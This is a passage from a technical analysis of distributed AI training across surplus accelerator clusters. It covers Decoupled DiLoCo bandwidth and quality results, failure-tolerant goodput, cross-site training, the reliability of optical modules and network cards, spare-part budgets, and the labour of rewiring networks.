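Douillard and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform equally well. This is fair for text, but all three dense models scored 0.6 to 2.1 points lower on vision with Decoupled DiLoCo. The gap seems to close with longer training. When the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the text scores were 70.1 and 69.8 and the vision scores were 58.7 and 58.8. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens scored slightly higher on both text and vision with Decoupled DiLoCo.

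The mixture-of-experts result is encouraging because each learner can balance load across its experts only within its own group. But these models are hundreds of times smaller than the 1.8-trillion-parameter example.

### What each extra group costs

Epoch AI is more cautious about quality. It cites a 2025 study of DiLoCo's scaling laws by Charles and colleagues, which measured how results change with model size and the number of groups. By Epoch AI's reading, going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of 6.

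For 32 islands the same trend gives a factor of about 2, so the 65,536 accelerators would do the work of about 33,000 in an ordinary cluster. This is fewer than the 39,300 that the old switches could connect without blocking, and far fewer than the equivalent of 56,600 that a 7:1 network above whole islands would provide. An owner with all the islands in one place would therefore do better to build the 7:1 network and exchange gradients at every step.

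Fewer, larger groups reduce the loss. If the owner used the eight-plane wiring to turn the 32 islands into four groups of 16,384, the loss would be a factor of 1.3, and the cluster would do the work of about 50,000 accelerators. An owner of ten clusters of 40,000 accelerators that cannot be moved would lose a factor of 1.6, but the ten together would still do the work of about 255,000 accelerators, more than six times what one cluster could do alone.

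These penalties may be too high for large models. Google DeepMind's own results allow a rough check, because they show how much scores improve with extra compute. The 5-billion-parameter model used about seven times as much compute as the 2-billion one, and the 9-billion model used 3.5 times as much again. At that rate, 1.5 times the compute would add about 1.6 points on the text benchmarks and 2.3 on the vision benchmarks. Decoupled DiLoCo lost far less than 1.6 points on text, but its vision loss at 5 billion parameters was close to the predicted 2.3. Charles and colleagues and the Decoupled DiLoCo paper both report that the method does better as models and training runs grow.

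Adding learners can still lower a model's scores. In runs without failures, a 2-billion-parameter model scored about the same with two, four and eight learners, but its average vision score fell from 37.6 with eight to 33.6 with 16. Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce this drop, but did not test that with 16 learners.

### A run across the United States

Google DeepMind has also trained a dense 12-billion-parameter model with one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the wide-area links ran at 2 to 5 Gbps, roughly what existing internet connections between data centres can provide.

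The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data centre. At 16 bits per parameter, a model this size sends about 14 gigabits per step, which a 5 Gbps link carries in about three seconds. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning ordinary training across regions would reserve much more bandwidth.

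They also simulated how much bandwidth a 5-billion-parameter model needs if its accelerators are to spend 90 per cent of their time computing:

| Method | 2 sites, 1-second steps | 8 sites, 1-second steps | 2 sites, 5-second steps | 8 sites, 5-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 104 Gbps | 183 Gbps | 21 Gbps | 37 Gbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | 1.7 Gbps | 3.0 Gbps | 0.34 Gbps | 0.59 Gbps |
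| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits | 0.43 Gbps | 0.75 Gbps | 0.08 Gbps | 0.15 Gbps |

At 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo needs about a sixtieth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. The bandwidth it needs increases in proportion to model size and decreases with longer steps. For 1.8 trillion parameters and 20-second steps, eight sites would need about 53 Gbps each. That is about half the 116 Gbps from the hand calculation for 32 islands, and both are well within what one 400 Gbps port can carry.

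### Failures in very large clusters

In ordinary training, a failure in one accelerator can interrupt the whole cluster, but Decoupled DiLoCo confines the interruption to one learner. Douillard and colleagues measured the benefit as goodput, the share of cluster time spent on useful training steps. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds.

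| Training method | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, stops after every failure | 72% | 57% | 27% | 18% |
| Ordinary, continues with fewer chips | 88% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

With 2.4 million chips, using eight learners instead of one raises goodput from 40 to 80 per cent. A system with M learners has about the same goodput as a single learner on a cluster M times smaller, so eight learners on 2.4 million chips have about the same goodput as one learner on 300,000.

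All these goodput figures come from simulation. The training runs used thousands of chips, and the team imitated failures in a larger cluster by reducing the batch to match. The benefit also depends on the failure rate, which the team chose arbitrarily. At that rate, eight learners would raise goodput by 10 to 16 percentage points in clusters of 150,000 to 300,000 chips, a more likely size for an owner of surplus accelerators. This would offset part of the quality penalty.

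Learners can also join during a run. In one test, a 2-billion-parameter model started with four learners, and four more were available for half of the total computation. Training finished 25 per cent sooner, without a loss of quality. Ordinary data parallelism gained nothing from the same extra chips, because copying the model to them and exchanging gradients over longer distances took as much time as the chips saved. An owner could therefore start training on the clusters that are ready and add the others as technicians connect them.

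### Larger models, with less evidence on quality

Import AI (2025) reported that other developers had used DiLoCoX, a variant of DiLoCo, to pretrain a much larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over 1 Gbps links. They called it the largest model anyone had trained effectively on a decentralised cluster. They also claimed a 357-fold speedup over ordinary all-reduce, but that figure mostly reflects how slow ordinary all-reduce is at 1 Gbps.

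A model's size is a poor guide to how much computation its training used. Epoch AI (December 2025) lists the largest pretraining runs over the internet as INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters), Protocol Model 8B and Consilience 40B. These runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

In INTELLECT-1, which used this method, groups trained for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent seven minutes exchanging 8-bit outer gradients. Epoch AI estimates that sending only a quarter of the gradients, in 4-bit form, would allow a model eight times as large over the same links. Streaming DiLoCo would overlap much of the remaining communication with computation.

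The largest active network that Epoch AI found was Covenant AI's Templar, which was training a 72-billion-parameter model at about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 1,500 H100s running at 30 per cent of their theoretical speed would match this, so the whole network did less computing than one of the 2,048-accelerator islands could. These runs show that training over slow links can work for models with tens of billions of parameters, but they do not show how it would behave with tens of thousands of accelerators.

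### Exchanging gradients at every step over long distances

Ordinary data parallelism, like low-communication training, can join distant sites if the links between them have enough bandwidth, because even 1,000 kilometres of fibre adds only about 5 milliseconds of delay to a step of several seconds.

NVIDIA tested this with Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, first on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre and then on about the same number split equally between two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart. The split run kept more than 96 per cent of the baseline speed, with communication between the sites overlapping communication inside them. NVIDIA sells the GPUs and the software, so it is reporting on its own product, but the result is plausible because Google already trains Gemini models across data centres in this way. With only two sites, each would send about 1.4 terabytes per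 step at four bytes per parameter, which takes 11 seconds over a 1 Tbps link.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a much larger case. It describes a 10-gigawatt training run across about two dozen sites in the eastern United States, near gas power plants with spare capacity. In the worked version, 23 sites form a ring of 4,800 kilometres of fibre and train a model with 72 trillion parameters, exchanging gradients at every step. Epoch AI concludes that the run is technically feasible, and the argument has three main steps:

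- **Step time.** Epoch AI estimates that batches stop being worth enlarging at about 1.1 billion tokens. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens then takes about 1.8 million steps, so a 100-day run has to finish a step in 4.8 seconds.
- **Delay.** If the exchange may add at most 5 per cent, it has about 250 milliseconds. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring, and the switches on the way add very little.
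- **Bandwidth.** At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients amount to 1.15 petabits. Links of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites carry them in about 190 milliseconds.

The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion to build the data centres. This estimate seems to leave out the transceivers. A 6-petabit link needs 7,500 modules of 800 Gbps at each end, or about 345,000 for the whole ring. If each long-distance 800 Gbps link costs ten times the $2,000 that Feng and colleagues assume for an ordinary one, the modules add about $3.5 billion. That is still a small share of the total, so Epoch AI's conclusion holds.

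The plan does not carry over to an owner after a cutoff, because it assumes that the developer can buy about 240 Tomahawk 5 switches for each site's links to its neighbours, or 5,500 in total. Decoupled DiLoCo with 16-bit numbers and H = 24 would need about a twentieth of the bandwidth of the ordinary exchange if that exchange could use the whole 4.8 seconds, and less than 1/400 if it had to meet the 250-millisecond target. Its effect on quality is somewhat uncertain, since nobody has tried it on a model anywhere near that size.

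### Training over the public internet

Epoch AI also considered whether thousands of small data centres or individuals could train a frontier-scale model by pooling their computers over the internet. It concluded that this is probably technically feasible, but that such a project is unlikely to gather enough compute this decade.

Consumers typically upload at about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years to train a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek's V3. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks developers could reduce the data sent by exchanging updates less often, lowering their precision and sending only the largest changes, although each method somewhat reduces quality.

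The harder problem is recruiting enough participants. The compute in decentralised training runs has grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with five times a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, the decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, and with the Bitcoin network, which suggest that decentralised networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times. That would leave room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate.

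This objection does not apply to an owner who already has the accelerators. Such an owner also avoids problems with volunteers, such as unreliable machines and possibly false results. Data-centre links of 100 Gbps or more are over a thousand times as fast as a home connection. The first half of Epoch AI's conclusion, on technical feasibility, is therefore the relevant one for a company or state with several clusters.

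### Room for the whole model

In DiLoCo, every group needs enough memory for the whole model. An island of 2,048 H100s can easily hold a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. But at the six bytes per parameter that Patel and Nishball's estimate implies, the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's example would need 432 terabytes, the memory of 5,400 H100s. An owner of smaller islands would have to merge some of them to train such a model.

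Sites with only a few servers could instead share a copy of the model. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines well-connected groups, which each hold a full model, with groups of weaker sites that split one model by layers. The weaker sites compress the intermediate results they must pass to each other at every step. All groups exchange updates every 50 steps and send only the largest 0.8 per cent of the values. Each group saves the values it did not send and adds them to later updates.

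In a test with a 512-million-parameter model and eight groups, compressing the intermediate results by 87.5 per cent in every group raised the loss by 3.8 per cent. When half of the groups trained without compression, the loss rose by 3.3 per cent. These increases are noticeable, and the models were very small. An owner with islands large enough to hold a full model has no reason to accept them.

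### Accelerators of different ages

In ordinary training, surplus clusters from different years would all run at the speed of the slowest. Douillard and colleagues tested Decoupled DiLoCo on this problem by running four learners on one generation of Google's TPUs and four on another. The slowest learners were 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10 per cent of random variation.

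When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84 per cent. With a quorum of one and no grace window, no chips sat idle, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because most updates included only one learner. With the grace window, goodput stayed at 100 per cent, the vision score recovered to 37.0, and the text score was slightly higher than with all eight. The model had only 2 billion parameters. The difference in speed was also small compared with the gap between an A100 and a B300, for example, and a gap that large could make the slower learners' updates arrive much later.

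### Links too slow to hide the exchange

Streaming DiLoCo avoids waiting for communication only if each fragment arrives within a few training steps. Two 2026 papers address links too slow for this.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) splits the exchange between groups into two parts. In the first, each group averages its parameters with everyone else's in the background while it trains. In the second, each group has to wait while it averages its newest changes with those of one randomly chosen partner. The groups' parameters never match exactly, but the background averaging keeps them from drifting far apart. Leaving out the second exchange removes all waiting but makes training noisier. In tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, the method also tolerated failed connections better than DiLoCo.

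*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps two versions of the parameters. Groups train one version while they exchange the update for the other, then swap the two. Each exchange can take as long as a whole round of local steps, and all groups still apply identical updates. On models of up to half a billion parameters and with up to 16 groups, LACCO reached a lower loss than other methods that overlap the whole exchange with training. It does not handle slow or failed groups.

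Neither method would help an owner much with 100 Gbps between its sites, because each fragment of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model, sent at 16-bit precision, would arrive in about 23 seconds. They would help an owner with only a few gigabits per second, because the same fragment would take many minutes at that speed.

### Reinforcement learning needs less of a single network

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve, for instance, a model's reasoning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, meaning the model runs but does not learn, so each copy of the model can do it on its own. The groups of accelerators need to exchange only text and, after each update, the new parameters.

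Inference also takes up most of the accelerators' time. According to Epoch AI, writing an attempt involves fewer operations than the training calculation that follows, but it takes more GPU time because memory speed limits it. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the attempts may come from a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so the inference groups can keep working while new parameters travel to them.

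Prime Intellect, a company that runs decentralised training, used this approach for the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2. More than 800 nodes generated attempts. Inference used four times as much compute as training, partly because a filter discarded sets of attempts from which the model would learn nothing.

At the same ratio, only about 13,100 of the 65,536 accelerators in the worked example would have to train. They fit into one group of 16,384, which eight of the old islands can form with their existing switches. The other 24 islands could write attempts without any back-end link to the training group. Each update would send each of these islands 3.6 terabytes of new parameters at 16 bits, which takes 72 seconds over one 400 Gbps port per island. The attempts sent back are much smaller, at 0.4 gigabytes for 100 million tokens of four bytes each.

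The evidence for this is limited too. INTELLECT-2 is far smaller than a frontier model, and Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place. Reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained model, so it helps most if the owner already has a strong one or can download one. An owner who must pretrain a new frontier model still has to choose between a thin network and DiLoCo. Epoch AI deliberately chose pure pretraining as a worst case for its 10-gigawatt example, since it expects much of such a cluster's compute to go into synthetic data and reinforcement learning instead.

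## Failure rates and the re-use of old equipment

The designs for joining old islands assume that every switch, module and network card works with the others and keeps working. That is reasonable for equipment of one generation from one maker. Across generations, some mismatches halve a link's speed and others prevent a connection. Parts also fail once the cluster is running, and after a cutoff the owner cannot buy replacements.

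### Mixing old parts

InfiniBand and Ethernet switches cannot pass data directly to each other because they use different packet formats and addresses. Many ConnectX-7 cards can run either protocol, so an owner can move an H100 server between the networks by changing a setting, but the switches have no such setting. An owner with 16 InfiniBand islands and 16 Ethernet islands therefore cannot use a spare InfiniBand switch to connect the Ethernet islands. Devices that translate between the two protocols exist, but few owners are likely to have enough of them to carry training traffic. Sending gradients between the two halves of the cluster over the front-end network would be easier.

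Ethernet switches from different makers can share a network. One of the clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe uses both Nvidia and Broadcom switch chips. But makers often design their congestion controls to work only with their own network cards, so a mixed network may have to run without those controls and lose some speed.

The number of lanes a network card uses determines whether it can share a switch port. In H100 clusters, a 400 Gbps port has four lanes of 100 Gbps. Newer 200 Gbps cards use two lanes of 100 Gbps, so two of them can share a port. The older 200 Gbps cards in A100 clusters use four lanes of 50 Gbps, so each one occupies a whole port and runs it at half speed. A switch with 64 ports at 400 Gbps can therefore serve 128 of the newer cards but only 64 of the older ones.

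An 800 Gbps port with eight 100 Gbps lanes splits into two ports for H100 cards. The newest InfiniBand switches reach 800 Gbps with four 200 Gbps lanes, so an H100 card would take up a whole port at half speed.

Old switches slow a fast network most when they sit in the middle of it. In Google's data centres, slow spine switches limited newer, faster blocks of servers (Poutievski 2022). When Google removed the spine from one network and connected the blocks directly, their total bandwidth to the rest of the network rose by 57 per cent. The 7:1 design for whole islands could tolerate slow switches better, because only gradients cross its top tier. With 200 Gbps core switches, the ratio would become 14:1 and the exchange between islands would take just under two seconds instead of just under one.

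The modules at the two ends of a fibre must also use the same wavelengths, lane speed and fibre layout. According to Poutievski, Google planned for this by keeping the same wavelengths across several generations of modules and requiring new modules to support the older speeds. An owner who collects clusters from different sources would have to sort the modules into matching pairs.

Some switches read an identification code in each module and disable the port if the code is not on the manufacturer's approved list. An administrator can often turn off this check, and technicians can rewrite the code with inexpensive tools. The short reach of multimode modules is harder to work around. By comparison, the 2 × 400 Gbps single-mode module that Meta introduced in 2024 reaches 3 kilometres, according to Meta's *OCP Summit 2025 The Open Future of Networking Hardware for AI* (2025).

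Network cards that plug into a standard slot can move to another server, but the single networking module that some operators chose for their H100 servers only fits boards designed for it. The module also takes different transceivers than eight separate cards do. These incompatibilities don't matter while the servers stay whole, but they limit which dead servers can supply parts to others.

| Mismatch | Effect | What the owner can do |
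|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand and Ethernet switches | No connection | Use the front-end network or a translating device |
| 200 Gbps card with 50 Gbps lanes in a 400 Gbps port | Half the port's bandwidth is lost | Keep old cards on old switches |
| 400 Gbps card in an 800 Gbps port with 100 Gbps lanes | None, if the port is split | Use a splitter cable or twin-port module |
| Different kinds of module at the two ends | Usually no connection | Sort modules into matching pairs |
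| Module not approved by the switch maker | No connection at first | Turn off the check or rewrite the code |
| Multimode modules between distant halls | No connection | Find single-mode modules or move the servers |
| Network module designed for another server board | No connection | Take spares from identical servers |

### Brief drops and permanent failures

An optical link sometimes drops for a few seconds and then recovers, which engineers call a flap. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) lists dust passing through the light path in a plug-in module as one cause. A flap doesn't use up spare parts the way a dead laser or network card does.

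Flaps are much more common than permanent failures. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulates a network for about 64,000 accelerators with 10 flaps a minute, each lasting 10 seconds. These are conservative worst-case figures from real clusters. At that rate, one or two links are down at any moment. If the network has one leaf-to-spine link per accelerator, each of those links flaps about every four and a half days.

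The damage from a flapping link depends on where the link is. Araujo and colleagues found that flaps between leaf and spine switches had almost no effect on OpenAI's training, because its network cards spread data over many paths and quickly avoid a bad one. OpenAI leaves these links in service and gives their repair low priority. In a job with 50,000 GPUs, a faulty module on a leaf switch made four links to network cards drop repeatedly for about a minute. The job slowed by about a quarter and then recovered, since each affected card had three other links.

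If the module in the network card stops working, all the card's links go down and training stops. H100 servers with ordinary ConnectX-7 cards are always vulnerable to this, and Patel and Nishball say that operators usually treat the whole server as down if a single card or module fails.

Software can reduce this loss by sending the data through the server's other cards. *R2CC* (2025) simulated clusters of up to 1,024 GPUs in which one server had lost one of its eight cards, and therefore 12.5 per cent of its bandwidth. Training slowed by less than 1.1 per cent. If this works on real clusters, an owner could keep using a server with one dead card and save the spare cards for servers that have lost several.

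### How often parts need replacing

Patel and Nishball consider a cluster in which each link between a network card and its leaf switch lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, one would fail about every 26 minutes, or about 20,000 a year. Servers with the single networking module have half as many links, which Patel and Nishball assume last four years on average, so one would fail about every 42 minutes.

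The five-year figure is an assumption that Patel and Nishball use to estimate how often a training job would stop. It probably covers link flaps as well as dead parts. Measured failure rates for links and modules are much lower.

According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), 0.057 per cent of the links between cards and leaf switches in Alibaba's production network fail each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would have 57 failures a month, or about 680 a year. The five-year assumption gives about 20,000 a year, roughly thirty times as many.

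Meta's tests of co-packaged optics provide another estimate, because Meta ran ordinary plug-in modules for comparison. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* reports that the co-packaged optics averaged 2.5 million hours between failures. Converge Digest's *PECC Summit Meta's Drew Alduino on AI Networking Reliability Walls* reports that Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, said they last about five times as long as plug-in modules. If the two figures describe the same kind of failure, a plug-in module lasts about 500,000 hours on average, or 57 years. A link with a module at each end would fail about once in 29 years, and 100,000 links would need about 3,500 new modules a year.

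That estimate rests on very little data. Meta had run its plug-in modules for about two million hours, which would have produced about four failures at that rate, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. ServeTheHome's figure also comes from Broadcom, which sells the co-packaged switches. Meta later tested a second generation of co-packaged systems for more than 50 million hours, but Alduino said the data was still evolving, according to Converge Digest.

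Optical links fail up to 100 times as often as copper cables, according to Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure*. An island with copper between its accelerators and leaf switches would therefore need far fewer spares.

Network cards may need replacing at least as often as optics. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that Alibaba attributes 9.1 per cent of its training failures to network cards and 6.7 per cent to optics. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the network causes 8.3 per cent of failures in InfiniBand clusters. These percentages count interruptions, many of which can be fixed without replacing a part.

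Most interruptions come from outside the network. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that Meta restarted its OPT-175B training run, on 992 A100s, more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours. The H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100. Patel and Nishball say that restarting a server fixes many of its problems, but some servers will fail for good. Their network cards and modules can serve as spares if they still work and fit the other servers.

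Switches also rarely fail. Each month, 0.051 per cent of Alibaba's leaf switches crash or have a critical error. If all switches fail at that rate, the 3,072 in the worked example would have about 19 failures a year. A reboot fixes some of them. OpenAI had to reboot four spine switches during a training job with 75,000 GPUs, and one that had stopped forwarding packets was working again two minutes after the reboot began.

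### How long spares would last

Suppose an owner has 100,000 links with two modules each, and 10,000 spare modules, which is 5 per cent of the modules in use.

| Estimate | Average time between failures of a link | New modules needed per year | 10,000 spares last | Links left after five years without spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year assumption, every failure needs a module | 5 years | 20,000 | 6 months | 61% |
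| Meta's module test | 29 years | 3,500 | 2.9 years | 92% |
| Five-year assumption, a tenth of failures need a module | 50 years | 2,000 | 5 years | 95% |
| Alibaba's links | 146 years | 680 | 15 years | 98% |

The last column assumes that the owner repairs links with parts from other failed links. A dead module leaves a working one at the other end, so two failed links can usually make one good link. The number of links then falls at half the failure rate. If a link runs for an average of T years between failures, the share left after t years is e^(−t/2T), or 61 per cent when t and T are both five.

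The estimate that assumes a tenth of failures need a replacement module falls between the two measured rates. Those rates suggest that module failures would shrink the cluster by a few per cent over five years, even without spares. The estimate in the first row looks far too pessimistic for permanent failures.

An idle cluster of the same kind would extend these times greatly. One with 100,000 links contains 200,000 modules, enough spares for ten years even in the worst case. An idle A100 cluster would be much less useful to an owner of H100s. With its 200 Gbps modules, a link would run at half speed at best, and the modules have a different shape from those in most H100 equipment.

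In the worked example, the 7:1 design leaves out 6,144 of the 65,536 accelerators, so the network card and module from each can serve as spares. That gives the cluster one spare of each part for every ten in use, and at Meta's failure rate the spare modules would last about six years. The spare cards might run out somewhat sooner if cards fail more often than modules, as Alibaba's figures suggest.

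The switches have far fewer spare modules, because the 7:1 design fills almost every switch port. If all the links are optical, about 97,700 twin-port modules are in use at the switch end and about 630 are left over. At Meta's failure rate, about 1,700 would fail each year, so the spares would run out within five months.

The owner could then take apart another island for its 3,072 modules, which would last almost two years. Over five years this would use up two or three of the 29 islands, or up to a tenth of the accelerators. Alternatively, the owner could leave some broken links between switches unrepaired. A leaf switch has 32 links to its spines, so each dead twin-port module removes about 6 per cent of its upward bandwidth.

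Used modules may also fail more often than new ones. High temperatures and repeated temperature changes wear out optics faster, according to Cisco's *The Critical Role of High-Quality Optics in AI Networks*. Modules from a busy AI cluster have already spent years in hot racks, and unplugging them lets in dust. But the weakest modules will probably have failed and been replaced before the cutoff. An owner with several clusters could record failures in each and take spares from the most reliable.

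### Rewiring a network

Moving cables takes the most labour. In a rail-optimised cluster, the two ends of a link can be up to 50 metres apart, which makes the initial cabling very slow, according to Patel and Nishball. If the leaf switch is in the same rack as the servers, the factory can connect and test those links before delivery. An owner who moves these racks whole would not have to reconnect those links.

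A fat tree is also hard to enlarge. *Jellyfish* (2011) argues that adding servers while preserving the tree's structure means replacing many parts and rewiring much of the network, and proposes connecting switches at random instead. To add a switch, a technician unplugs a few links and connects their loose ends to the new switch. Large data centres have not widely adopted random networks, possibly because their cabling, routing and congestion control are more complex.

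Google found a way to enlarge fat trees while they carry traffic. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Minimal Rewiring*, describe a layer of patch panels between the spine and the blocks of servers below it. The long fibres from both sides end at the panels, so technicians can change which switches connect by moving short jumpers in one place. Google then rewires the network in stages:

1. Software redirects traffic away from the links that will change.
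2. Technicians move the jumpers.
3. Software compares the new connections with the plan and tests each link for errors.
4. Technicians repair faulty links and the software brings traffic back.

At first, Google rewired every link at the patch panels, usually in four stages to keep about 70 per cent of the network's capacity available. The newer method uses an optimisation program to find a layout that keeps as many old connections as possible. In one realistic example, adding a block of servers to a network with 78 blocks meant moving 6,063 of its 28,056 links in two stages, instead of moving all of them. Across 4,500 simulated expansions, the average number of stages fell from 4 to 1.29. Google has used the method in its own data centres since 2017.

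Rewiring is faster still with optical circuit switches because software changes the connections. Poutievski reports that it was 9.6 times as fast as with patch panels in the median case and 3.3 times as fast on average. Google's rewiring projects ranged from a few hundred links to tens of thousands. An owner that joins its islands only once would gain little from such switches, and patch panels are cheap and contain no chips.

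Joining 32 separate networks changes more of the wiring than Google's examples, which mostly add a few blocks to one large network. In the 7:1 design, each of the 29 islands has to move at least 256 links to its extra spines, and all the islands together need 8,584 links to the core switches. That is about 16,000 changes, or one link in eight.

The owner could also rewire groups of eight islands into DeepSeek's eight-plane design. Each island's network would become one of the eight planes, so the links between leaf and spine switches could stay in place. But seven in eight accelerators would have to connect to a different island's leaf switches. That would take about 57,000 changes, and many of the cables would have to cross the hall.

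There is no obvious published figure for the labour per link. If a technician takes 20 minutes to remove, label, reconnect and test each link, 40 technicians working 40 hours a week would finish the 7:1 design in a little over three weeks and the eight-plane design in about 12 weeks. These times exclude moving servers and finding faults in old parts.

xAI and Nvidia built the first Colossus cluster faster than this. If its network had three links per GPU, they connected 300,000 links in the 122 days that Lightwave reports, or nearly 2,500 a day. At that pace, the 16,000 changes would take a week and the 57,000 about three weeks, but xAI was working with new parts.

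Many reconnected links may fail at first. Poutievski lists wrong cabling, loose plugs, dust, and worn cables or optics as causes of failed tests in Google's networks. Google moves on to the next stage once more than 90 per cent of the links have passed, and leaves the last repairs until the end. If a tenth of the 16,000 changed links in the 7:1 design failed their first test, technicians would have to clean, reseat or replace parts on about 1,600 of them.

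Faulty network cards can be harder to find. Anthony and colleagues regularly had cards that reset their links during training on Zyphra's AMD cluster, and finding a faulty one involved running communication tests between GPUs. They wrote scripts to find such cards automatically. An owner with tens of thousands of used cards would need similar software before the first training run, and would benefit from testing each island while its old network is still intact.
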